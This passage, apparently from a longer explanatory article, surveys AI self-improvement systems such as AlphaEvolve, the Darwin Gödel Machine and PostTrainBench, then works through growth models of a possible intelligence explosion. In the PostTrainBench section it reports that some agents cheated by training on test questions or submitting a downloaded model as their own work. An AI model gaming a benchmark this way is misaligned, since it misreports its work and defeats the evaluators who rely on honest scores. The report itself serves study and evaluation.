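The newer Claude model did no better than the older one with the first agent's simple tools, but it scored almost ten points higher with the evolved tools. Better surrounding code and a better model therefore each increase the benefit of the other. The loop could produce only the code, and the newer model came from Anthropic.

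This run ended after about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer one would have brought further gains. Its best agent matched the best human-designed open-source agent for SWE-bench but fell short of the best commercial ones. They acknowledge that the unchanged model limits what the agents can do. They also kept the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive fixed, and they assumed that a higher coding score means a greater ability to self-improve. That assumption is plausible, since an agent modifies itself by writing code, but fixing a reported fault differs from deciding which feature is worth adding.

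Later systems have loosened these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This comes closer to measuring the ability to improve. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. Another system, Hyperagents, can edit the code for its own improvement procedure.

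### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has made a change that affects how a language model is trained. To define a problem, a person supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change and writes an evaluator, code that runs each new version and returns a score (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Google's Gemini models then read earlier versions with their scores and propose edits. AlphaEvolve runs the edited programs through the evaluator, stores the promising ones and uses them as examples for the next round.

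The engineers applied AlphaEvolve to a kernel used in training Gemini. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, and this one multiplies matrices, which are tables of numbers. The chip multiplies large tables in blocks, and the best block size depends on the shape of the tables and many details of the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for choosing the block size and scored each candidate by how fast the kernel ran on real chips. The engineers used half of the table shapes for the search and kept the other half to check the result. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule had, and it cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days, whereas such work had previously taken engineers several months.

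AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. It achieved a 32% speedup in a kernel used to run a language model. In mathematics, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement for this case in 56 years.

The saving in training time is a real case of a model helping to make its successors, because Gemini models proposed a change that shortens the training of later Gemini models. Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve works better with a better language model, so the gain could in principle improve the next search. But the effect is small. If every round cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 rounds. Further gains from this kernel are also limited, because the two percentages imply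 that it accounted for only about 5% of training time, and eliminating it entirely would have saved no more than that.

More progress requires new targets, and people have to choose each one and write an evaluator for it. An evaluator is the kind of test for improvement that Good could not find for intelligence in general. AlphaEvolve cannot work on problems that require experiments by hand. It can revise some of the instructions it gives its language models, but the models don't change during a search. If Google used the saved 1% for more training, the next model might be slightly better, but engineers would not learn from the saving how to build a better one.

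### Machines that do research and train models

An automated research system that Chris Lu and colleagues described in *Nature* in March 2026 does more of the researcher's job. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), it came up with research ideas, tested them in experiments and wrote up the results, and one of its papers passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. They call it an early proof of concept. Lu's team had submitted three papers, and workshops accept preliminary work and set a lower standard than the conferences that host them.

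The reviewers judged the paper, but the system that wrote it did not change. A self-improvement loop would require someone to find something useful in the paper and build it into the next version of the system. The result shows that a machine can go through all the stages of a small research project, but not that its research makes the next machine better.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests work that leads more directly to a better model. It gives AI agents small language models that have not yet gone through post-training. Each agent has ten hours on one high-end chip to raise a model's score on one benchmark. The agent can search the web, choose its own data and use any training method, but it receives no starter code and cannot train on the test questions or submit a different model. The test pairs each of four models with each of seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations.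 Another language model checks for cheating, and a run that breaks the rules gets only the original model's score.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train a model to write short Python functions. Claude found a dataset online, wrote a filter to remove test questions and began training on about 203,000 examples. The training hit a time limit after nearly six hours, with 38% of the planned steps done. Claude then cut the dataset to 20,000 examples, trained again and repaired a missing file. The model solved none of the problems at the start, 28.7% after this second attempt and 37.3% after a last round of training. The use of Claude cost $4.62.

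The average scores in the original paper were:

| Method | Weighted average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained models | 7.5% |
| Untrained models shown a few worked examples | 18.1% |
| Models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Developers' own post-trained versions | 51.1% |

The best agent roughly tripled the untrained score, but more than two-thirds of that gain was possible without any training, because untrained models often fail by not answering in the expected format, which a few examples in the prompt can correct. Agents did beat the developers on some narrow targets. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version, though the agent trained its version only for this test and Google had trained its version to do many things well.

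Some agents also cheated by training on test questions or by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own work. EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic was an early case of the same problem. A program tasked with raising a score may find a way to do so without making the improvement the score is supposed to measure.

Scores have risen quickly since then. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, list 33.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 on a later version of the test. In their own runs, which gave every agent the same standard prompts and skills and some datasets in advance, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.4%. That closes about two-thirds of the gap between the untrained models and the developers' versions. In ten of its runs, DeepSeek's model trained the small model on a larger model's answers. This works well when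 a stronger model already exists, but a company trying to build the world's strongest model has no stronger one to use.

Gao and colleagues also trained models to be better at post-training. They turned published research into 281 practice tasks, had frontier models attempt them, and kept 324 sessions in which the agent had worked sensibly and the model it was training had improved. They then trained two smaller models on those sessions. The larger model's score on PostTrainBench rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same setting. The training improved the model's ability to improve models, which is what Good's argument requires. But the examples came from other models, and Gao and colleagues did not use the trained model to train its successor. The method also provided few useful examples where the frontier models had failed. Their sessions on hard competition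 mathematics rarely produced an improvement, so few passed the filter, and the new model remained weak at that kind of training.

### What is the "self"?

Most of these systems divide the work between several things, although the term "recursive self-improvement" suggests a single thing that works on itself. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is. The answer depends on where one draws the boundary. AlphaEvolve's search program improved a kernel without changing itself, but if the system is all of Google, including its engineers, chips and models, then it made itself 1% quicker at training Gemini. Only this wider system, which includes people, contains a loop.

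Salvaggio doubts that a loop without people would keep improving. He compares it to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, with the sound repeating until only noise is left. The comparison fits a model that learns only from its own unchecked output, but it fits AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine less well because they measure how fast a program runs or whether a repair works in each round. Those measurements add new information, as long as they measure the right thing.

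His better argument is that such measurements exist for only part of research. He describes a study in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished conference papers and graded the agents' work. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they did badly at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and recognising when to abandon an approach. Lu and colleagues' system had an easier task in one respect, because it could choose its own questions. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), published in *Der Spiegel*, reports a similar view from the computer scientist Zitong Yang, who says that people still decide which part of the code an AI system should improve, and that the main gap is the system's weakness at checking its own results. Neither argument shows that the gap is permanent, but both identify work that people still did in 2026.

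Readers can test any claim of self-improvement by finding out whether the part that improves also does the improving, and whether the next round starts from a better improver. The systems above give these results:

| System | What improves | What does the improving | Does the next round start from a better improver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-compiling compiler | Its own speed | The compiler, using its authors' ideas | It is faster, but has no new ideas |
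| EURISKO | Heuristics | Heuristics, with Lenat's help | Sometimes |
| Gödel machine | Any of its code | Its proof searcher | Yes, if it ever finds a useful proof |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code around a language model | That code and the unchanged model | Yes, within the model's limits |
| AlphaEvolve | Kernels and other programs | Gemini models and a mostly fixed search method | Only if people train and install a better Gemini |
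| Lu and colleagues' system | Nothing in the system itself | The system writes papers | No |
| PostTrainBench agents | Small language models | Larger language models | No |
| Gao and colleagues' trained models | Skill at post-training | Researchers, using other models' sessions | Not yet |

Researchers can check the last column by giving the old and new improvers the same starting program and compute, then comparing what each produces. Zhang and colleagues came close to this when they ran their system with a fixed designer. The comparison would have to cover several rounds and record the size of each gain, because gains can shrink until progress levels off, as they do in Chalmers's halving series, even though every machine in it is better than the one before.

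## The mathematics of a self-improvement loop

No one has yet recorded the gains from many rounds of self-improvement, so researchers have written equations for the loop and worked out what would follow if the equations held. This work can show what an explosion would depend on, but it cannot show that one will happen.

### Solomonoff's accelerating computers

Suppose that engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and that AI systems running on those computers then take over the engineering. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's "speed explosion", so the lengths have a finite total:

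2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Nearly all the growth comes at the end. Speed has risen only fourfold after three years, but it reaches a thousand times its starting level about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year.

Ord uses this toy model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. It simplifies one from *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), whose author had spent his career on the theory of machine learning. Ray Solomonoff assumed slower progress, with the price of computing halving every four years, and he included a budget:

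dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac, where a = (ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.173

Here c is the size of the computer science community, including both people and machines, relative to its starting size; x is the computing power a dollar buys, which also starts at 1; and R is the rate of spending on AI researchers. In the first equation, spending adds researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, a community twice as large makes the price fall twice as fast.

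For any positive R, c reaches infinity in a finite time. If R is 1, one year's budget would buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price, and Solomonoff calculated that c then reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of the budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, because the falling price offsets much of the cut.

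Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he did not expect one here. For the middle budget, he forecast only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. The critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper at an exponential rate, which had so far required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He had only "a faith based on performance of the past" for technologies that nobody had discovered yet.

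### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, worked through the same series with 18-month doublings, which ends after 36 months. He doubted that real progress would follow it even roughly, but he thought it contained an important hint. If faster chips make faster engineers, chips should improve faster than they did under human engineers, unless they became much harder to build at just that moment. This is a good reason to expect some acceleration, but a weaker reason to expect it to continue, since chips could become harder to build at any later point.

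Chip speed is also only one of the things that an AI system could improve. Yudkowsky put the general question as one about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking ability a system gains when it uses the ability it has to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. He borrowed a measure from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons, and the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each one leads to. The reaction dies out if the factor is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. He sorted views about AI in the same way:

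- With a factor below 1 there is an "intelligence fizzle". Each improvement leads to a smaller one, and building AI systems may not even be worth the cost.
- With a factor just above 1 there is "intelligence combustion". AI systems gradually take over more of the economy's thinking, and growth speeds up smoothly.
- With a factor well above 1 there is an intelligence explosion. A system rewrites its software and buys more hardware, and it becomes far more capable before it needs any new chip factories.

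Those who expect self-improvement to fizzle out argue that many problems need exponentially more computing for each further step in performance, so returns grow only with the logarithm of the work. Suppose a system puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself and gets back ln(1,000), or about 6.908 units. If it adds those to its work, it gets back ln(1,006.908), or about 6.915 units, and further rounds hardly change the return.

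Yudkowsky thought history counted against the logarithmic argument. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had a rating of around 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 at about a fifth of that speed because its programmers had found better algorithms, which the logarithmic argument leaves out. But Yudkowsky also cited evidence of poor returns. The number of scientific papers had grown exponentially, for example, and he doubted that this had brought faster change. He concluded that no single historical curve settles the matter, and he asked each side to write its assumptions as growth curves so that others could calculate the consequences.

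The nuclear comparison also shows that a loop's growth rate depends on how long each round takes as well as how large a gain it produces. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, the multiplication factor was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the reactor had reached the same factor without the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

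### One equation, three kinds of growth

The simplest growth curve relates the speed of improvement to the current level of capability:

dA/dt = kA^p

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, A is capability, dA/dt is its increase per year, and k is a constant. The growth exponent p sets how strongly present capability affects further progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, kA^(p−1), so each doubling of A multiplies that rate by 2^(p−1).

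If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. Capability goes on increasing, but more slowly than an exponential. If p is exactly 1, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, and A passes every finite level by the date

t* = 1 / ((p − 1)g)

where g is the growth rate at the start. As an example, let A start at 1 with a growth rate of 0.693, which would double it every year if the rate stayed the same:

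| Years | A if p = 0.8 | A if p = 1 | A if p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 14 | 32 | 368 |
| 7 | 30 | 128 | 44 million |
| 10 | 77 | 1,024 | Past every finite level |

When p is 1.2, the model diverges after about 7.2 years. Each doubling takes about 87% as long as the one before, so the doubling times add up to a finite total, as they do in Solomonoff's series. When p is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. After ten years the growth rate has fallen to about 0.29, and A takes almost two and a half years to double.

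In the first year, adjacent columns differ by only about 5%, which is less than most measures of AI capability could detect. The date of divergence also depends heavily on p. It is about 14 years away if p is 1.1 and about 72 years if p is 1.02.

The 1960 population model that Thorstad cites is a case of this equation with p equal to 2. Its authors expected the population to become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), who give this date in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, noted a month beforehand that the population was still finite.

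Using the equation also means assuming that A has no ceiling. For any value of p, A eventually passes every level, so no exponent can reproduce Chalmers's halving series, which never exceeds 1.214 times its starting level.

### Where the exponent comes from

Economists supplied a way to derive p from facts about research. Earlier theories of growth had predicted that a larger research effort would make an economy grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries did not fit that prediction, and proposed a model in which research has diminishing returns. Its central equation is:

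dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity.

The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 62%, because some of them repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β represents the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If β is 0.5, the growth rate from the same number of researchers halves once technology is four times as good. With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore keeps slowing. In Jones's model, growth stays exponential only because the number of researchers keeps rising. If that number grows at a rate n, technology's growth rate settles at λn/β.

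AI changes what supplies the researchers. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software, and let A be the efficiency of that software. If engineers make it twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The amount of research labour is then compute multiplied by efficiency, L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, everything before the last A is a constant, so this is the growth equation again, with

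p = 1 + λ − β

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, meaning that more researchers speed up progress by more than the growing difficulty of ideas slows it down. For example, values of 0.7 for λ and 0.5 for β give 1.2, the explosive case in the table, while swapping them gives 0.8, the slowing case. Many researchers express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which must exceed 1. Li and colleagues mention an estimate with a 90% range for r of about 0.7 to 2.1, which allows either outcome.

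Adding compute changes the speed of growth but not its type. If λ is 0.7, doubling the compute raises the growth rate by 62% and moves the divergence in the example from 7.2 years to about 4.4. If p is below 1, progress speeds up after a single doubling of compute, then slows down as before.

Ord points out that this models efficiency, not intelligence. When A rises a millionfold, the chips can run a million times as many AI researchers, but none of them is cleverer than the first. He suggests calling the result an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". The model may understate what could happen, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. After finishing his paper, Solomonoff had a similar thought. He expected one large machine to do much more science than several small ones with the same total capacity, since its parts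 could exchange ideas in full detail, while human colleagues have to put theirs into words. The efficiency model cannot show whether machines would reach Good's ultraintelligence, because it has no variable for a researcher's intelligence.

The model also assumes that λ stays the same for any number of researchers, so in Jones's equation a large enough L makes progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this assumption implausible. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test each improvement, often over several rounds.

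Trammell therefore adds a second limit, which is how well researchers can divide up their work and combine the results. He calls the means of doing this, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents, "parallelization technology". Useful research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of coordinating them. If coordination improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the earlier result stands. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion comes later. If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate only once. An r above 1 is still necessary in this model but is no longer enough. Copies of an AI system may be much easier to coordinate than people, since they start with the same knowledge and can share code and results at once, but Trammell regards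 this as one large jump that does not end the problem. He admits that hardly anyone has measured the effect. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and observing when the extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

Feedback from outside software research would work in the opposite direction. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several areas of research that help one another, in an economy where higher output pays for more research. In their model, growth explodes if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if the software loop alone does not. In their simple simulation, fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to singular growth within six years.

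### Growth that comes in steps

In the growth equation, anything faster than exponential growth is singular. Ord shows that this is a quirk of the formula. Let f(A) be any rule that gives the speed of improvement at each level of A. Climbing a small distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to pass every finite level is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from the starting level to infinity.

Growth is singular if this integral is finite. For f(A) = A log A it is infinite, although growth is much faster than exponential. The nth doubling takes time roughly proportional to 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so capability might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million, over equal periods. Ord suggests this could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rises slowly as the number grows,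 in proportion to log A. Total progress would then follow A log A. But duplicated effort or harder ideas could easily change that growth rate, so he considers this a narrow possibility in continuous models.

It stops being narrow once the model includes the time that each improvement takes. The equations so far treat feedback as instantaneous, as if a slightly better algorithm made AI researchers slightly more productive at the same moment. In practice, engineers have to finish a system before it can help them with the next. Write A_n for capability after n trips round the loop:

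A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

If capability starts at 1 and follows the explosive rule f(A) = A², the continuous version diverges after one year. If each round takes a year, capability instead goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. With year-long rounds, capability stays finite at every date under any rule for the gains, because a finite number of finite steps has a finite total. Singular growth requires infinitely many rounds before some date, so the rounds have to get shorter and shorter.

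Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Let T_n be the length of the nth round and ΔA_n the gain from it. His theorem says that growth is singular if and only if both of these conditions hold:

1. T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … has a finite total.
2. ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … exceeds every finite number.

The proof is short. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish before a fixed date, and their gains raise A above every finite level by then. If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so the total gain by then is finite. If the second fails, A stays below some ceiling no matter how many rounds there are.

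Infinitely many generations fit into a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Generations lasting 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, take two years in total. If they last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, the total grows without limit, although the first million generations take only about 14 years.

If rounds shorten too slowly, growth is not singular, however large the gain per round. Ord gives two extreme examples. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all in about two years and one month, yet the growth is not singular. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. This growth is singular, but it takes about a hundred years to diverge. One year before the end, after some 10^200 rounds, A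 has risen by only about 460. The first process would be far more dangerous to live through, so whether growth is singular is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

Generation time is also easily confused with doubling time, the time A takes to double. If each round takes a year and the gains become enormous, the doubling time falls towards zero, but the generation time stays at one year and growth is not singular. Growth is singular in Solomonoff's series because each round doubles A and the rounds get shorter.

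Li and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a continuous equation that includes a delay. In their model, the difficulty of finding ideas depends on current software, but the number of AI researchers depends on software from some months earlier, because companies take time to deploy improvements. They proved that any fixed delay prevents singular growth, however large r is. Growth can still be extreme. With a three-month delay and r at about 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles every 6.4 months. At that pace, software a thousand times as efficient as the original would become a million times as efficient in 6.4 months and a trillion times as efficient 6.4 months later. The proof does not cover loops that also have instantaneous feedback.

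### A floor under the generation time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that engineers could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can already rewrite the code around its own language model in seconds, but that code is a small part of what makes the system good at research, so the gains soon run out if the model stays the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine had this limitation. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Better AI systems might shorten each of these loops considerably, but each probably has some minimum length.

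To see what a minimum does, return to the simplified version of Solomonoff's model and suppose that no round can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, as before. After that, every doubling takes three months:

| Months since the start | Speed without a floor | Speed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 |
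| 48 | Past every finite level | 32 |
| 60 | – | 512 |
| 120 | – | 537 million |

With four doublings a year, speed now grows exponentially, by a factor of sixteen every year. The floor changes the mathematics greatly because speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. The difference matters less to people, since growth has still gone from a doubling every two years to a sixteenfold increase every year, and the two columns are identical for the first 45 months.

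The outcome also depends on the gain from each round. If every round at the floor adds the same amount, growth becomes linear. If every round adds the same percentage, growth becomes exponential, as in the table. If the percentage keeps rising, growth stays faster than exponential but is still not singular. Ord finds the exponential case quite plausible and describes an explosion with several phases.

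At first people do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI systems take over the work, generation times fall and the growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential for a while, as with the shrinking doubling times in the table. Once the generation time nears its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed. Finally, capability approaches some ceiling and levels off. On this view, an equation with p above 1 could describe the second phase well, even though capability never becomes infinite.

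### Kinds of ceiling

The standard way to add a ceiling to exponential growth is a second term that starts out tiny and grows:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here K is the ceiling. If K is a million times the starting level, the growth rate at the start is almost exactly k. It has fallen by only a tenth when A reaches 100,000 and by half when A reaches 500,000. Someone measuring the early part of the curve would therefore see almost no sign of the ceiling. At sixteenfold a year, the process in the table would reach 100,000 a little under seven years after the start, and 500,000 only about seven months later.

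Ord lists several points where an intelligence explosion could stop before reaching the limits of intelligence itself, which many writers assume are the only limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, would sometimes lose an unfair game, and could not predict some chaotic systems. It would also need matter and energy, and spreading beyond the solar system to get more would be slow. An explosion could also stop well below these limits. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be much worse than some undiscovered kind of algorithm. Training data could run short on subjects that people rarely put into words. The first self-improving system might also pass on to its successors a weakness that none of them can overcome.

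A system can also stall without coming close to perfection in any respect, because it becomes too large or complicated to improve further. Good raised a similar worry in 1962 about brains with too many neurons. If any of these lower ceilings applies, an explosion need not end with an all-knowing, perfectly rational machine. Explosions that begin with different systems might also end at different levels.

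### Why a finite record cannot settle the matter

Data from a finite period cannot establish whether growth is singular. The integral that determines this runs to infinity, as do both sums in Ord's theorem, and the data cover only the beginning, which cannot determine whether the total is finite. Suppose that engineers could measure A perfectly and found that it had followed the growth equation with p at 1.2 while rising a thousandfold. If p fell to 1 as soon as A passed the highest level they had measured, growth would be exponential from there on. Similarly, a measured p of 0.8 would not rule out singular growth, since p could later rise above 1.

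Rising growth rates are not enough either. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would increase by a factor of more than a thousand after one year and about three trillion after two, but it would still be finite at every date.

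Researchers can draw firmer conclusions if they assume they know the form of the equation, but even then the data help less than one might hope. Li and colleagues modelled research as separate improvements that arrive at random, more often as capability rises. In this model, singular growth is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, but its date depends partly on luck. If each improvement doubles capability, the next is due in 4.5 months on average, and r is about 1.39, there is a 90% chance that divergence comes between about 10 and 32 months from now. When the next doubling is due in one month, the range has shrunk to between about two and seven months, but it is just as wide in proportion to the time left. These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

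Li and colleagues also calculated how soon an observer could tell such an explosion from steady exponential growth. They assumed an ideal observer who sees every improvement immediately, knows how fast improvements arrived at the start, and knows exactly how much faster they would come in an explosion. If each improvement doubles capability, their formula implies that even this observer needs roughly eight of them to reach 95% confidence. By the ninth, the expected time left is less than 9% of what it was at the start. Smaller and more frequent improvements would reveal the acceleration earlier. Real observers have a harder task because they see model releases and benchmark scores rather than every improvement, and they do not know the size of the acceleration in advance.

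Measurements can still change how likely an explosion seems. Ord counts a p above 1 over some range as limited evidence for an explosion, and thinks it would also help to know whether p has been rising or falling. He gives particular weight to how far and how quickly generation times can shrink, and suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report these times. A halt in their decline would be evidence against singular growth, but the company reporting them could still be improving its systems sixteenfold a year.

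## Whether research gets harder faster than the researchers get better

Once AI systems do all the research on AI software, progress speeds up if λ, the effect of adding researchers, exceeds β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Economists and AI researchers can't observe either exponent directly, so they infer both by comparing how fast a technology has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown.

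### Chips and crops

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, made this comparison for computer chips, crops, medicine and individual firms. They defined research productivity as

growth rate of the technology ÷ effective number of researchers

They counted researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of highly educated workers, which gives the number the money could have hired. If ten people improve a product by 5% a year and a later team of twenty also improves it by 5% a year, research productivity has halved.

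The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century. In a 2017 version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by an average of 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years. Crops show a similar decline. According to *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat have risen by 1.5% a year since 1960, while research productivity has fallen by 4 to 6% a year. In the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, Clancy points out that research effort on corn and soybeans rose at least sixfold without speeding up the growth in yields, but effort on cotton and wheat stayed roughly constant for long periods.

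Research productivity fell at similar rates in chips and crops, but their returns to research effort differed greatly. These returns, r, are the number of times a measure of technology, such as chip density, doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. From 1971 to 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r was around 5. Crop yields grew by 1.5% a year and research effort by roughly 4 to 6%, so r was between about 0.25 and 0.4.

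Research productivity can therefore fall even when r is far above 1, so Thorstad's point that good ideas get harder to find does not by itself rule out an explosion. Chips improved without an explosion because people designed them, and doubling the transistors on a chip does not double the number of chip designers. The figure of 5 can't be applied directly to AI software. Chan and colleagues note that Bloom and colleagues counted all research spending, including equipment, and that r would be lower if only the number of researchers grew.

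### Calculating r from growth rates

In Jones's model r equals λ/β, so it is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. Estimating it does not require separate values for the two exponents, because steady growth in research effort leads to steady growth in technology at λ/β times the rate:

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

For example, if efficiency triples every year while research effort doubles, r is ln 3 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.6. Researchers usually measure efficiency by the compute needed to train a system to a given level of performance. If 2025 methods need a third of the compute that 2024 methods did, efficiency has tripled.

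### Estimates for AI software

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, March 2025) was an early attempt to apply this to the whole question. It concluded that an explosion was plausible because the returns to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate after automation. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) extended the work by modelling the initial jump in speed and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. Davidson and Houlden say both studies draw heavily on one set of estimates from 2024.

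*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives new estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of papers published in each subfield. For output, they had only an average rate of improvement, such as a threefold gain in efficiency each year, so they started from a wide range of possible exponents and gave more weight to those that reproduced the observed trend.

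The central estimates of r ran from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest was for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both included 1. Taken at face value, these figures favour acceleration but are far from establishing it.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that avoids counting papers. They looked at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, when its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Spending figures suggested that compute accounted for about two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third. In logarithmic growth rates, which turn multiplication into addition, this gives

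r ≈ 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

where 1.1 is the growth rate of efficiency, 1.3 that of compute and 0.85 that of staff. The result is just below the threshold, whereas the paper counts put r above it.

In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers grows but the stock of chips does not. If labour is only a third of research effort, doubling the researchers adds much less than doubling both researchers and chips. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this would cut all their estimates to a third, putting every one below 1. The size of the cut depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments.

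### Tenfold in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues used the estimates from paper counts to work out how fast progress might accelerate:

1. They averaged the exponents for the three subfields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39.
2. The difference, λ − β, is 0.39. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), which is about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long.
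3. A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes log₂(10) ÷ 0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. They rounded this up to nine.
4. They took 4.5 months as the length of the first doubling, from recent estimates of progress in training efficiency.
5. Adding up nine doublings gives 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

At the end of that time, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues do not present this as a forecast, and the result depends on several assumptions:

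- AI systems do every research task, with nothing left for people to do.
- Research effort doubles whenever efficiency doubles. If AI systems become cheaper to run, this follows directly, because the same chips run twice as many. If they become cheaper to train, the company gets a better system instead of more copies. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the effective workforce still doubles, which they call potentially questionable.
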